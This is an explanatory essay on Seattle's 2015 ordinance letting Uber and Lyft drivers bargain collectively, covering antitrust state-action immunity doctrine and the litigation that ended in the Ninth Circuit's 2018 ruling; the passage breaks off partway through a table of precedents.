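# Seattle's ride-hail driver bargaining ordinance and state-action immunity in new technology markets

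## Antitrust law, state-action immunity and the legal position of ride-hail drivers

In December 2015 Seattle passed an ordinance that let drivers for Uber, Lyft and taxi dispatchers bargain collectively over their pay and terms. The drivers were independent contractors, so the law treated each as a separate business. No US city had given such workers bargaining rights before. The US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, and an Uber subsidiary sued the city. In May 2018 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* that the ordinance was not immune from federal antitrust law, because Washington State had neither clearly authorised the price bargaining nor supervised it.

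The ruling matters outside the taxi trade because the same law applies to any state or city that wants competitors to agree on something for the public's benefit, including a state that wants rival AI developers to agree on safety measures. Understanding the case requires some knowledge of antitrust law, state-action immunity and the terms of Uber's contracts with drivers in 2015.

### Price-fixing, and who counts as a competitor

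Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination . . . or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" among the states. Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts confine the ban to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the actual harms to competition and benefits against each other. A few kinds of agreement, most notably price-fixing among competitors, are per se violations, which are illegal without any inquiry into their effects.

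Good intentions do not excuse a per se violation. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), a case about rent control, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a city's landlords would break the law if they agreed among themselves to stabilise rents, even if they acted out of concern for their tenants and the rents were reasonable. Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate parties, so a single firm that decides alone to charge a high price does not violate it.

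Two drivers who are separate businesses and agree on the least they will accept for a ride are in the same position under section 1 as two petrol stations that agree on the price of fuel. The same is true if they agree on the most they will pay for something they both buy, since a buyers' cartel also replaces competition with agreement. Employees who form a union also stop competing with one another over wages, and an economist might see little difference, but Congress and the courts have exempted employees' unions from most of antitrust law, and federal labour law protects their bargaining. Whether a driver is classified as a contractor or an employee can therefore decide whether joint bargaining is a protected right or a suspected conspiracy.

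### The drivers' position in 2015

Uber and Lyft set the fare, collected it from the passenger through the app, kept a percentage and passed the rest to the driver. Formally, though, the driver was the companies' customer, and the percentage was a ride-referral fee that the driver paid them. Ocampo (2025), in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'*, a fact sheet from the worker-advocacy group National Employment Law Project, likens this commission to the fee that a seller pays Amazon for access to its marketplace. The ride-referral fee became central to the Seattle case.

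The commission varied by city and by the date a driver joined. Uber had recently raised its commission to 20 percent when Fortune's *In price wars, some Uber and Lyft drivers feel the crunch* (2014) came out. Lyft's standard commission was also 20 percent, though Lyft had suspended it during a round of fare cuts. Uber then charged new drivers more, and Ocampo dates a 25 percent commission for new San Francisco drivers to 2014. In May 2015, *Some part-time Uber drivers are earning less money* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) reported that Uber was testing larger, tiered fees on some new drivers in San Francisco and San Diego. By that September, new drivers in five more cities were paying 25 percent, according to a Forbes report quoted in *A few updates* (Slee, 2015). Seattle is not among the five, so 20 percent is a fair guess for most Seattle drivers at the time.

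GeekWire's *Uber adds $1 Safe Rides Fee* lists Seattle's 2014 prices for UberX, the company's basic service, as $2.14 to start, $1.63 a mile and 30 cents a minute. At those prices, a five-mile trip lasting fifteen minutes would have come to $14.79. A 20 percent commission would have taken $2.96, leaving the driver $11.83 to cover fuel, insurance, the car and the driver's time. The passenger also paid the $1 fee in the article's title, which Uber did not count as part of the driver's earnings. No public body controlled any of these amounts. According to a City of Seattle staff paper with mid-2015 figures, the city and King County set taxi rates and limited taxi licences, but did neither for Uber and Lyft.

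In 2022 both companies stopped taking a fixed percentage of the fare. They separated what the passenger pays from what the driver receives, and kept the difference. Ocampo cites an estimate that Uber's share had reached 42 percent by the end of 2024. The Stand (2025), a labour news site, puts the share at 35 percent, using tax summaries that the Drivers Union collected from 347 Uber drivers. Both estimates come from the drivers' side of the argument, and both are well above the 2015 level.

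The drivers had no route to a union under federal law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and obliges their employers to bargain. It does not cover independent contractors, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Game On! Federal Appeals Court Revives Antitrust Challenge*, its account of the Seattle litigation. Uber and Lyft classified their drivers as contractors. Drivers elsewhere were disputing that classification in court, but the Seattle ordinance accepted it and created a separate bargaining process for contractors. Because the ordinance could not by itself exempt anyone from the Sherman Act, Seattle relied on state-action immunity.

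### Raisins and state policy

The state-action immunity doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States. Prices soared during the First World War, then crashed while growers kept planting (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Parker v. Brown*, 2013). In 1933 the state legislature passed an Agricultural Prorate Act to prop up farm prices.

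Under the Act, ten growers could petition a state commission for a marketing programme covering their crop and district. The governor appointed eight of the nine commissioners, and the state's Director of Agriculture was the ninth. The commission held a public hearing and had to find that a programme would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits. A committee chosen mainly from the growers' nominees then drafted the terms. The commission held another hearing and could approve the draft or change it. The growers then voted, and the programme took effect only if 65 percent of them, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented. After that, selling outside the programme was a crime.

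The raisin programme of September 1940 let a grower sell only 30 percent of the standard crop through ordinary channels. Half went into a "stabilization pool", from which the committee could not generally sell below the market price, and at least 20 percent went into a surplus pool for by-products and other diversions. When the programme began, the price growers received rose at once from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Brown, a grower and packer who had already contracted to sell raisins from that year's crop, sued to stop the state from enforcing the programme.

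The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if private persons had organised it by agreement, but upheld it. The Act does not mention states, and in a federal system where the states are sovereign, the Court would not lightly infer that Congress meant to override a state's control of its own officers. The growers' vote did not make the programme a private agreement, because the legislature had made the vote one condition of its own regulation, and a state commission adopted the result and enforced it.

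The Court added that a state cannot confer immunity merely by authorising people to violate the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful, a limit that has generated most of the litigation since. The state must have a real policy and back it, but the opinion left later cases to decide how courts would recognise such a policy.

### Who acts, who authorised it, who supervises

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test that courts use for state-action immunity in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) (*Midcal*). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file price contracts or price schedules with the state. One wholesaler's posted prices for a brand bound every other wholesaler in the same trading area, and anyone who sold for less risked a fine or the loss of a licence. In 1978 the state charged Midcal, a distributor in southern California,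 with selling 27 cases of wine below the Gallo winery's scheduled price. Midcal admitted the charge and challenged the pricing system itself.

The Court set two conditions for immunity. The state must have clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise the policy. California met the first condition because its legislature had openly meant to permit this kind of price-setting. It failed the second because officials did not set the prices, review whether they were reasonable, regulate the terms of the contracts or monitor the market. They enforced whatever the trade had filed. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

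Comparing the wine scheme with the raisin programme shows how important supervision is to state-action immunity. Both schemes restrained price competition, and the state punished people who did not comply. But a commission had examined the raisin programme and could have rewritten it, whereas no official had to review the wine prices and decide whether to allow them.

To apply the test, a court first asks who is restraining competition. If the state legislature is doing so directly, the restraint is the state's own and the inquiry ends. If it is anyone else, the court asks whether the state authorised the displacement of competition. If private parties are acting, the court also asks whether officials have, and use, the power to review and reject their decisions.

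| Who restrains competition | Must the state have clearly articulated the policy? | Must officials actively supervise? |
|---|---|---|
| The state legislature | No | No |
| A city | Yes | No |
| A state board of people from the trade it regulates | Yes | Yes |
| Private parties | Yes | Yes |

The row for trade boards reflects a 2015 Supreme Court decision about North Carolina's dental board. Seattle based its defence on the rule for cities, so that row needs more explanation.

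### Why a city is not a sovereign

*Parker* immunity rests on deference to states. A city has only the powers its state gives it, so it has no immunity of its own. To be immune, it must show that its restraint on competition carries out a state policy.

A general grant of self-government does not give a city state-action immunity. Colorado's constitution gave its cities broad "home rule" over local affairs, and Boulder relied on that power when it restricted cable television. The Supreme Court refused immunity in 1982 because Colorado had left Boulder free to regulate cable television however it chose, or not at all, and so had no state policy on the matter.

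Three years later, a city won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985). Eau Claire, in Wisconsin, ran the only sewage treatment plant available to four neighbouring townships. It would treat sewage from homes there only if the residents voted to join the city and also used its sewage collection service. The townships, which wanted to compete for the collection business, called this an unlawful monopoly. Wisconsin's statutes authorised cities to run sewage systems and decide where service would stop, but did not mention competition. The Court found this authority sufficient for immunity because a power to refuse service foreseeably produces anticompetitive effects, and no legislature can be expected to list every effect of a statute.

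Lawyers still disagree about how foreseeable the effects must be. The State of Washington's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the States of Washington and California* (2018), which fourteen states and the District of Columbia filed in support of Seattle, quotes the Supreme Court's 2013 standard, under which the displacement of competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power the state delegated. A power does not meet this standard merely because a city could conceivably use it to restrain competition.

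*Hallie* also settled that a city acting for itself needs no active supervision by the state. The Court treated supervision as a way to prove that conduct serves state policy. Private parties need that proof because they presumably act for their own gain, but a city presumably acts for the public, and elections and open-meeting laws help to check its conduct. A city might still put local interests ahead of the state's, but the Court thought the clear-articulation requirement was enough to guard against that.

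A footnote limits this leniency by requiring active supervision when a private party regulates on behalf of a state or city, even if the state's policy is clear. Seattle could therefore avoid the supervision requirement only if the city itself, rather than the drivers and companies doing the bargaining, was restraining competition.

### When antitrust law displaces a statute

A law needs immunity only if it conflicts with the Sherman Act, and many laws that reduce competition do not. The test for challenging a law as written, before it is applied, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Norman Williams Company* (1982). Californian liquor importers had been bypassing distillers' chosen distributors by buying from wholesalers in Oklahoma, whose laws were understood to require distillers to sell to every wholesaler in the state. California responded with a statute that barred importers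 from bringing in a brand of spirits unless the brand owner had designated them. A state court struck down the statute, reasoning that it authorised per se antitrust violations.

The Supreme Court reversed. Federal antitrust law preempts a statute on its face, displacing it altogether, only if the statute requires or authorises conduct that violates antitrust law in all cases, or puts irresistible pressure on private parties to violate it. In effect the conduct must be a per se violation, because conduct judged under the rule of reason will be lawful on some facts. A distiller's choice of who may distribute its brand falls under the rule of reason, so California's statute survived. An importer could still sue over a particular distiller's use of the statute.

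*Fisher* extended this test to city ordinances. Berkeley had capped rents on about 23,000 homes, and a city board controlled every adjustment. The Court acknowledged that the caps might well have the same economic effect as a landlords' cartel. But the city had imposed them unilaterally, and without an agreement there was no per se violation of section 1. The Court contrasted this with what it called a hybrid restraint, in which the government enforces terms that private parties choose. The wine scheme in *Midcal* was one, as was a Louisiana law that let liquor distributors hold a retailer to minimum prices it had never agreed to.

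Collective bargaining over a ride-referral fee looks closer to the wine scheme than to the rent board, because drivers and companies would negotiate the price themselves. Seattle responded that no agreement would be binding until a city official approved it.

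## How the ordinance worked and how it was challenged

Council members Mike O'Brien and Nick Licata introduced the bargaining bill in September 2015, and the council passed it by eight votes to none on 14 December, according to the city's legislative record for *Ordinance 124968* (2015). It became law without Mayor Ed Murray's signature. The ordinance took effect on 22 January 2016, but the companies had no duties under it until a "commencement date", which started a series of deadlines. The original text put that date between July and September 2016. The council amended the ordinance to allow more time, and the city set the date for 17 January 2017.

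### The council's reasons

The council presented the ordinance mainly as a way to make hired transport safer and more reliable. *Opening Brief of Defendants-Appellants City of Seattle et al* (Holmes, Narver and colleagues, 2017), filed on appeal, reprints the council's findings. According to the findings, companies alone set drivers' terms and could cut pay or remove a driver from dispatch without warning, and a driver negotiating individually had no power to resist. Minimum labour standards did not protect drivers either, because the companies treated them as independent contractors.

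In its findings, the council gave two reasons why bargaining would improve safety. Drivers who had negotiated their terms would be more likely to stay in the job, and experienced drivers are safer and more dependable. Better pay would also relieve the financial pressure that leads drivers to work too many hours, speed between trips or put off repairs. As evidence, the council said collective negotiation had reduced accidents in other industries, including other parts of the transport industry, but it named no study and gave no figures for Seattle.

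The council emphasized safety and reliability because Washington's statutes let cities regulate taxis and other hired cars for those purposes, and it needed the ordinance to fall within that power. The council also stated in its findings that the city was immune from antitrust liability. That statement could not bind a federal court, but it shows that the council expected an antitrust challenge.

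### Choosing a representative

An organisation that wanted to represent drivers first needed the city's approval. It had to be a registered non-profit whose bylaws let drivers join and take part in running it, and it needed either experience negotiating agreements or a demonstrated commitment to doing so. The Seattle Medium, a local newspaper, reported that draft rules also required applicants to disclose their financial health and any criminal background. Organisations had 30 days from the commencement date to apply, and the director of the city's Department of Finance and Administrative Services had 14 days to answer each application.

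An approved organisation then notified each driver coordinator whose drivers it hoped to represent. A coordinator that had contracted with 50 or more drivers in the 30 days before the commencement date had 75 days from that date to give the organisation a list of its "qualifying drivers", with their addresses and any e-mail addresses and phone numbers the coordinator held. The organisation could use the list only to ask drivers for their support. If it sold or published the list, it risked fines of up to $10,000 a day and private lawsuits.

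Once it had the list, the organisation had 120 days to collect signed statements of interest from a majority of the qualifying drivers, which took the place of a ballot. Seattle's *Rule FHDR-3, Certification of an Exclusive Driver Representative* required the statements to include set wording explaining that the organisation would negotiate for all the company's drivers, including about payments, and that the city would have to approve any agreement. A driver could revoke a signature before the organisation submitted it. The city had 30 days to verify the signatures and certify the organisation as the company's exclusive driver representative. Drivers could sign for more than one organisation, so if two organisations both had majorities, the city would certify the one with more valid signatures.

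Drivers made this choice company by company. *For-Hire Driver Representation and Collective Bargaining* (2017), a City of Seattle brochure for drivers, explained that a majority at Eastside for Hire, a local car company, would not bind drivers at Uber or Lyft. If a campaign failed, the company could not face another within 12 months of it.

### The 52-trip rule

The council let the finance director decide which drivers counted towards the majority. An earlier draft of the bill, Seattle City Council's *An Ordinance relating to taxicab, transportation network company, and for-hire vehicle drivers* (2015), would have counted only drivers who had made at least 150 trips for the company in the previous 30 days. That averages five trips a day, which few part-time drivers could have managed.

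The final test was much easier to pass. Under the City of Seattle's *Rule FHDR-1, Qualifying Driver and Lists of Qualifying Drivers*, a licensed driver qualified by making at least 52 trips for the company, starting or ending in Seattle, in any three-month period of the preceding year, or about four trips a week. The driver also had to have begun working with the company at least 90 days before the commencement date. The director reasoned that someone who drove this much had enough of a stake in the company's service, and knew enough about the conditions affecting its safety and reliability. The city's web page *For-Hire Driver Collective Bargaining* illustrated the rule with a driver called Hassan, who qualified because he had made ten Lyft trips a week since July 2016.

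Occasional drivers could object that they had no say in choosing a representative whose contract would apply to them. A driver who made three Lyft trips every week would have completed 156 in a year but never the 52 in three months needed to vote, while someone who made 52 trips in one month and then almost stopped would have qualified. Trips for different companies could not be combined, so a driver who made 40 trips for Uber and 40 for Lyft in their best three months would have had no vote at either company, and might have ended up under contracts at both.

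The director's reasoning answers only part of this objection. It is a fair argument for giving regular drivers the main say on safety, but a weaker one for giving them the main say on what an occasional driver should pay Uber for a passenger. But counting everyone with an account, including people who had stopped driving, could have made a majority almost impossible to reach.

### Payments and the other subjects of bargaining

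After certification, the representative and the company had to negotiate in good faith. City of Seattle's *Rule FHDR-4, Subjects of Bargaining* listed the subjects they had to cover:

- vehicle equipment standards
- training and safe driving practices
- criminal background checks on prospective drivers
- the "nature and amount of payments" between drivers and the company
- minimum hours of work
- conditions of work
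- rules for drivers, including discipline and removal from the app

They also had to discuss whether drivers must join the representative's organisation or pay it, although neither side could force that issue into arbitration.

The antitrust case depended on the ordinance's payments clause. Price-fixing is a per se violation, whereas a court would probably judge an agreement between drivers and Lyft on how to check a car's brakes under the rule of reason. The clause was broad enough to cover the ride-referral fee, so all of a company's drivers could negotiate together, through their representative, what each would pay the company for referring passengers.

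The council could hardly have left payments out of the bargaining, because its second safety argument was that better-paid drivers would feel less pressure to drive dangerously. Bargaining only over subjects such as brakes and background checks would not have reduced that pressure.

### Arbitration and the city's review

If the two sides had no agreement 90 days after certification, either could require the other to go to arbitration. They could choose an arbitrator together or take turns striking names from a list of seven until one remained. City of Seattle's *Rule FHDR-5, Interest Arbitration* allowed the arbitrator to write new terms rather than pick one side's final offer, as some arbitration systems require. The ordinance directed the arbitrator to consider, among other things, drivers' expenses, how the company and its drivers divided the revenue from customers, and what other drivers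 earned in Seattle and similar cities. A company could also ask the arbitrator to consider its finances and its need for a reasonable return.

No agreement, negotiated or arbitrated, could take effect until the finance director approved it. To approve it, the director had to find that it promoted "safe, reliable, and economical" transport and the ordinance's other goals. The director normally had 60 days to decide and had to explain the decision in writing. Under the City of Seattle's *Rule FHDR-6, Approval of an Agreement*, the director could hold public hearings and ask the parties for data. The factors to consider included drivers' hours, the supply of cars, the areas they served, and whether customers could still afford the fares.

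If Seattle's director found a driver agreement inadequate, the director had to send it back with reasons. The ordinance let the director recommend changes but not make them, so the parties or the arbitrator would always write the price terms. California's raisin commission, by comparison, could alter a draft programme itself.

The director could also withdraw approval if an agreement no longer served the ordinance's goals. The director first had to give both sides written notice and a chance to respond, and usually an opportunity to negotiate a fix. Withdrawal ended the whole agreement, since the director could not remove a single clause, and the parties then had to bargain again.

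### A company with 10,000 qualifying drivers

Suppose a ride-hail company has 10,000 qualifying drivers and takes a 20 percent commission. The table gives the latest day for each step, counted from the commencement date, if everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody gets an extension.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | An organisation asks the city for approval |
| 44 | The city approves it |
| 58 | The organisation notifies the company |
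| 75 | The company hands over contact details for 10,000 drivers |
| 195 | The organisation submits statements of interest from at least 5,001 of them |
| 225 | The city certifies it as the exclusive driver representative |
| 315 | The two sides reach an agreement, or one of them demands arbitration |
| 375 | The finance director approves or rejects a negotiated agreement |
| 450 | If there was no agreement, the arbitrator proposes one |
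| 510 | The finance director approves or rejects the arbitrator's proposal |

If the representative persuaded the company to cut its commission from 20 to 15 percent, the driver would keep 74 cents more on the five-mile UberX trip priced earlier at $14.79. The finance director would have to consider whether that money was likely to keep experienced drivers on the road, and whether the company would raise fares to recover it. If the director approved the agreement, it would bind the company and all its drivers for up to four years, or up to two if the agreement came from arbitration. If the director rejected it, the commission would stay at 20 percent while the two sides resumed bargaining.

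If the company also had 5,000 drivers below the 52-trip threshold, the support of 5,001 people would have been enough to set the commission for 15,000.

Starting from 17 January 2017, this timetable would have led to a decision on a negotiated agreement by late January 2018, or on an arbitrated one by June, but Seattle never reached that stage.

### The first lawsuits

The US Chamber of Commerce sued the city in March 2016 on behalf of its members, which included Uber, Lyft and Eastside for Hire. A federal district court dismissed the suit that August as premature. No organisation had yet asked to represent the companies' drivers, so none of the companies faced imminent injury from the ordinance. In January 2017 Uber also challenged the city's rulemaking in state court. It lost in March and appealed.

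Teamsters Local 117, a union that already sponsored associations for Seattle taxi drivers, was the only organisation to apply for approval. The city approved it on 3 March 2017, and the union asked twelve driver coordinators for their lists of drivers. The Chamber filed a new suit on 9 March, and Rasier, an Uber subsidiary, joined it the following month. They argued that the ordinance authorised a per se violation of the Sherman Act, and that federal labour law and several state laws also barred the ordinance.

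The lists were due in early April, and on 4 April Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily stopped the city from enforcing the ordinance. He thought the Chamber had raised "serious questions" about both conditions for state-action immunity, though he did not find that it would probably win. In the Ninth Circuit, serious questions are enough for a temporary injunction if the plaintiff also faces likely irreparable harm and has much more to lose from delay than the other side. Lasnik warned that the order "should not be read as a harbinger" of the final result.

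On harm, Lasnik accepted that drivers' names and contact details were not trade secrets, but thought that disclosing them would hurt the companies by revealing their most active drivers. Disclosure was also the first step in a process that threatened the companies' business model. Holmes and colleagues, appealing for the city, replied that the union could not lawfully share the lists and that the Chamber had offered no evidence that it would. They added that nobody would have to bargain until a majority of a company's drivers had signed. The city's reply is fairly convincing on the lists alone but weaker on the business model, because the ordinance existed to change how the companies set drivers' terms.

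### Lasnik dismisses the case

Four months later, Lasnik dismissed the suit in *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2017). He agreed with the Chamber that its suit was no longer premature, because a specific union was now pursuing specific companies. He also assumed that drivers who jointly set their prices would commit a per se violation. But he now found both conditions for immunity satisfied, because Washington's taxi statutes authorised the city to displace competition and the finance director's review was adequate supervision.

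The Chamber's labour-law claims also failed. It argued that city officials could not enforce the ordinance without deciding whether drivers were employees, a question for the federal National Labor Relations Board. Lasnik rejected this because nobody in the case claimed that drivers were employees, and the Chamber itself insisted that they were contractors. He also dismissed its other claim, that Congress had meant to leave contractors' bargaining unregulated by anyone.

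The order came on 1 August 2017, but Lasnik kept the April injunction in place until a related case, *Clark v. City of Seattle*, was decided.

### The drivers who did not want a union

Eleven Uber and Lyft drivers had brought *Clark* the day after the Chamber refiled, with lawyers from the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, a group that opposes compulsory unionism. In their complaint, National Right to Work Foundation's *Independent Drivers v Seattle Complaint* (2017), they objected to the ordinance giving one organisation sole authority to negotiate for all of a company's drivers. They argued that federal labour law displaced the ordinance. JD Supra's *Court Tosses Lawsuit by Drivers Challenging Seattle Ridesharing Union Ordinance* recounts their argument that it also violated the First Amendment by transferring their speech rights to a representative they did not want. They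 also claimed that handing over information from their driving licences would break a federal privacy law. After they sued, the city dropped state driving-licence numbers from the required lists.

Lasnik dismissed this suit too in August, and the injunction ended. On 24 August he refused to block the ordinance while the Chamber appealed, finding in *Order Denying Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2017) that the public's interest in the ordinance's goals outweighed any harm from disclosing the lists. The next afternoon the city gave the companies five days to comply. In its *Motion for Emergency Injunction* (2017), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Ninth Circuit to step in before the 30 August deadline, warning that the Teamsters would use the lists to organise "collective price-fixing negotiations". The appeals court blocked the ordinance in September, as Insurance Journal's *Court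 Blocks Seattle Law Enabling Rideshare Drivers to Unionize* (2017) reported.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the drivers' appeal in August 2018. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Clark v. City of Seattle* (2018) held that their claims were still premature because no union had won majority support at their companies and no contract was imminent. According to Justia's case summary, *Clark v. City of Seattle* (2018), the court did not consider it a concrete injury even if a company was about to give the union their contact details.

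The companies could sue at this stage because the ordinance had already given them a deadline and a legal duty, with fines for ignoring it. Their drivers could not, because they had no duties yet and their main complaint was about a representative who might never be certified.

The Chamber's own appeal was more successful. In May 2018 the Ninth Circuit revived its federal antitrust claims, holding that the ordinance met neither condition for state-action immunity (Justia, *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle*, 2018). The court upheld Lasnik's dismissal of the labour-law claims.

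## Whether Washington's taxi statutes authorised bargaining over platform fees

A city has no immunity of its own, so Seattle had to show that its ordinance carried out a policy of Washington State. The city relied on four short provisions of the Revised Code of Washington (RCW), two about taxis and two about hired cars more generally. None mentions collective bargaining or the fees drivers pay to the companies that find them passengers. Judge Lasnik thought the provisions were broad enough to cover both, but three Ninth Circuit judges disagreed and reversed him in May 2018.

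### What the legislature enacted

In *RCW 81.72.200* (1984), the Washington State Legislature declared the safety, reliability, and "economic viability and stability" of taxi service to be matters of statewide importance, and stated its intent to let cities and other local governments regulate taxis "without liability under federal antitrust laws". Boulder had lost its immunity case two years earlier, and the legislature may have mentioned antitrust to spare Washington's cities the same result.

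The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.72.001* (1996) uses much the same wording for hired cars, including the antitrust clause, but leaves out economic viability. The omission is slightly awkward for Seattle because the 1996 law was the one that covered Uber and Lyft drivers, if either did, and drivers' earnings are more obviously connected to economic viability than to safety.

Companion provisions set out what cities may do. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.72.160* (1996) lets cities, counties and port districts "license, control, and regulate all for hire vehicles" in their areas. It lists six powers:

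1. regulating who may enter the business
2. requiring a licence for each vehicle, and revoking it if the operator breaks the rules
3. controlling the rates charged for the transport service "and the manner in which rates are calculated and collected"
4. regulating routes and operations, including access to airports
5. setting safety and equipment requirements
6. imposing "any other requirements adopted to ensure safe and reliable" service

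The list of powers over taxis in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 81.72.210* (1984) is nearly identical. It adds insurance to the fifth power, and the third expressly includes dividing a city into zones as the basis for fares.

The argument over Seattle's ordinance was mostly about the third power, the only one that deals with prices, and the sixth, the only open-ended one. According to MRSC, a non-profit that advises Washington's local governments, a 2022 state law displaced most local regulation of ride-hail companies, with exceptions for certain Seattle and King County ordinances, so the lists now matter much less for those companies.

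### Who pays whom on a $20 ride

Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a ride and the company keeps 25 percent, leaving the driver $15. The driver could earn another dollar for a trip of the same length in two ways.

| | Passenger pays | Company keeps | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position, 25 percent fee | $20.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Drivers bargain the fee down to 20 percent | $20.00 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
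| City raises the fare, fee stays at 25 percent | $21.33 | $5.33 | $16.00 |

Nobody in the case doubted that Washington had let its cities raise fares. In its *Reply Brief of Appellants* (2017), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce even accepted that the statutes could immunise an agreement among transport providers to fix what passengers pay. The Chamber objected to drivers collectively changing the company's share while the passenger's price stays the same.

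The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with the Chamber. It held that when a state gives its cities power over passengers' fares, it does not also give them power over the fees drivers pay to be matched with passengers.

The result looks odd as policy. Raising fares, which the statutes clearly allowed Seattle to do, costs the passenger $1.33 for each extra dollar the driver receives, and the company keeps the other 33 cents. Lowering the platform fee through bargaining, which the court held the statutes did not authorise, costs the passenger nothing, at least until the company changes its fares. But state-action immunity depends on what the legislature chose, and legislators who wanted cities to control taxi fares might have had no view about how drivers and dispatchers should divide the money.

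### Lasnik's reading

When Lasnik temporarily blocked the ordinance in April 2017, he doubted that statutes about rates and licences extended to contracts between drivers and referral companies. By August he had changed his mind. He reasoned that the legislature had expressly allowed cities to displace competition in for-hire transport to make the service safe, reliable and stable, and had left the means to them. Seattle's method was new, but in his view a city does not lose immunity through "creativity" in pursuing the state's goals.

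Lasnik relied mainly on the sixth power. The city council had found that collective bargaining makes transport safer and more reliable, so he treated the ordinance as one of the "other requirements" that the state allowed. He declined to ask whether the council was right about the benefits, because he thought that doing so would lead federal judges to review local policy whenever someone claimed that a city had used its powers unwisely.

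At the hearing, the companies also argued that the statutes did not cover them at all. They said they only supplied technology to people who drove passengers, so Seattle could not regulate them as transport services, just as it could not regulate the maker of a driver's GPS device. Lasnik found this disingenuous. Unlike a GPS manufacturer, Uber and Lyft contract with the drivers, match them with passengers and handle the billing. The companies had also said in their complaint that their apps helped meet unmet demand for passenger transport.

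Lasnik was surely right about that, and the federal agencies that later opposed Seattle were willing to assume that he was. But this shows only that Seattle could regulate Uber, not that the state had permitted the city to let Uber's drivers jointly negotiate one of the company's prices.

### The federal agencies intervene

In November 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, filed the *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) in support of the Chamber. The commission had approved the filing by two votes to none (Federal Trade Commission, 2017). The agencies addressed only clear articulation and took no position on whether the city's supervision was adequate or whether the drivers were employees.

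The agencies argued that Seattle had regulated a different market from the one the legislature had addressed. The state statutes concern the terms on which passengers buy transport, and never mention the separate market in which drivers and companies deal with each other. In support, the agencies pointed to the powers listed in the statutes. Controls on entry, fares, routes and equipment all affect the service a passenger receives, and the only price on the list is the one the passenger pays.

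The Chamber drew the same line between the two markets as the agencies but described the second market differently. The agencies said drivers sold their services to Uber, while the Chamber said Uber sold referrals to drivers. So on the $20 ride, the agencies saw a driver paid $15 for work, and the Chamber saw a driver who had bought a $5 service. Disagreement among its supporters about who the buyer is slightly weakens the market definition. The Chamber answered that this makes no difference, because on either description the passenger's purchase and the driver's deal with the company are separate transactions. On this view, even if Uber itself sells the ride, it still has to reach separate terms with the driver.

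The agencies then attacked Lasnik's use of the sixth power. They argued that if Seattle could let drivers bargain jointly because better-paid drivers are safer, it could also let tyre manufacturers agree on the price of taxi tyres, since good tyres are safer too, and do the same for mechanics. The Chamber extended the list to fuel suppliers, landlords and even grocery stores.

The grocery store example is far-fetched, but Lasnik's reasoning does not easily exclude tyre makers. He distinguished Uber from a GPS manufacturer on the ground that Uber organises the rides. That explains which companies provide transport, but not which prices the state was willing to exempt from competition. A city could always find that a higher income for some supplier would improve safety.

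The Chamber's brief also compared Uber to a health insurer, which contracts with doctors, controls what they charge and handles the bills, but does not practise medicine. However, patients pay an insurer to carry financial risk, which is a distinct product, while an Uber passenger pays only for the ride. The brief's comparison with firms that lease cars to taxi companies is closer, because such a firm may do no other business and its charges come out of what passengers pay. Yet few people would read a power to regulate taxi fares as permission for taxi companies to fix the price of those leases.

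### Express authority first, foreseeable effects second

The Ninth Circuit first asked whether the state had expressly authorised the city to displace competition in the relevant market. The court would consider whether the particular anticompetitive effects were a foreseeable result only if the state had given that authority. On this approach, foreseeability helps to determine how far an existing authority extends but cannot create one.

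The outcome depended on where the court began its analysis. Seattle's supporters wanted it to start from the goals of safety and reliability and ask whether bargaining was a predictable way for a city to pursue them. The court instead started from the fee and looked for a provision giving cities power to displace competition over it. It found none, so it did not reach the question of whether bargaining was predictable.

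This can be reconciled with *Hallie*, where the city won because the effect on competition was foreseeable. Wisconsin had expressly let its cities decide where their sewage service would stop, and the city used that power when it refused to serve the neighbouring townships. The legislature had therefore addressed the conduct itself, though not its effect on competition. Washington's legislature had not mentioned bargaining over platform fees, unless the sixth power counts as mentioning it.

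Lasnik gave great weight to the clause on antitrust liability. He said the case was stronger than the usual foreseeability case because the state had expressly authorised anticompetitive results. But the Ninth Circuit held that a state cannot confer immunity by declaration, a limit that goes back to *Parker*.

That answer alone is too simple, because Washington attached its declaration to a list of real regulatory powers. The clause is also good evidence of intent, stronger than any Eau Claire could show, because it shows that the legislators knew cities might restrict competition and accepted it.

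The Chamber had a better answer. It accepted that the clause proved the legislature had contemplated some anticompetitive regulation. But the clause protects the regulation of "for hire transportation services", so it cannot settle how much that phrase covers. It makes the grant of immunity clearer but does not extend it. The clause therefore protects a city's control of fares, but it protects bargaining over referral fees only if those fees were already part of "for hire transportation services".

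### Six precedents

Both sides relied on earlier cases in which a defendant claimed that a government's regulation of one activity also authorised a related restraint on competition.

| Case | What the government had regulated or authorised | The disputed restraint | Immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) | The practice of law | Minimum fees for lawyers | No |
| *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976) | Electricity rates | A utility's programme of supplying light bulbs | No |
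| *Southern Motor Carriers v. United States* (1985) | Trucking rates | Truckers' joint rate proposals | Yes |
| *Medic Air v. Air Ambulance Authority* (1988) | Ambulance dispatch | Restraints on competing air ambulances | No |
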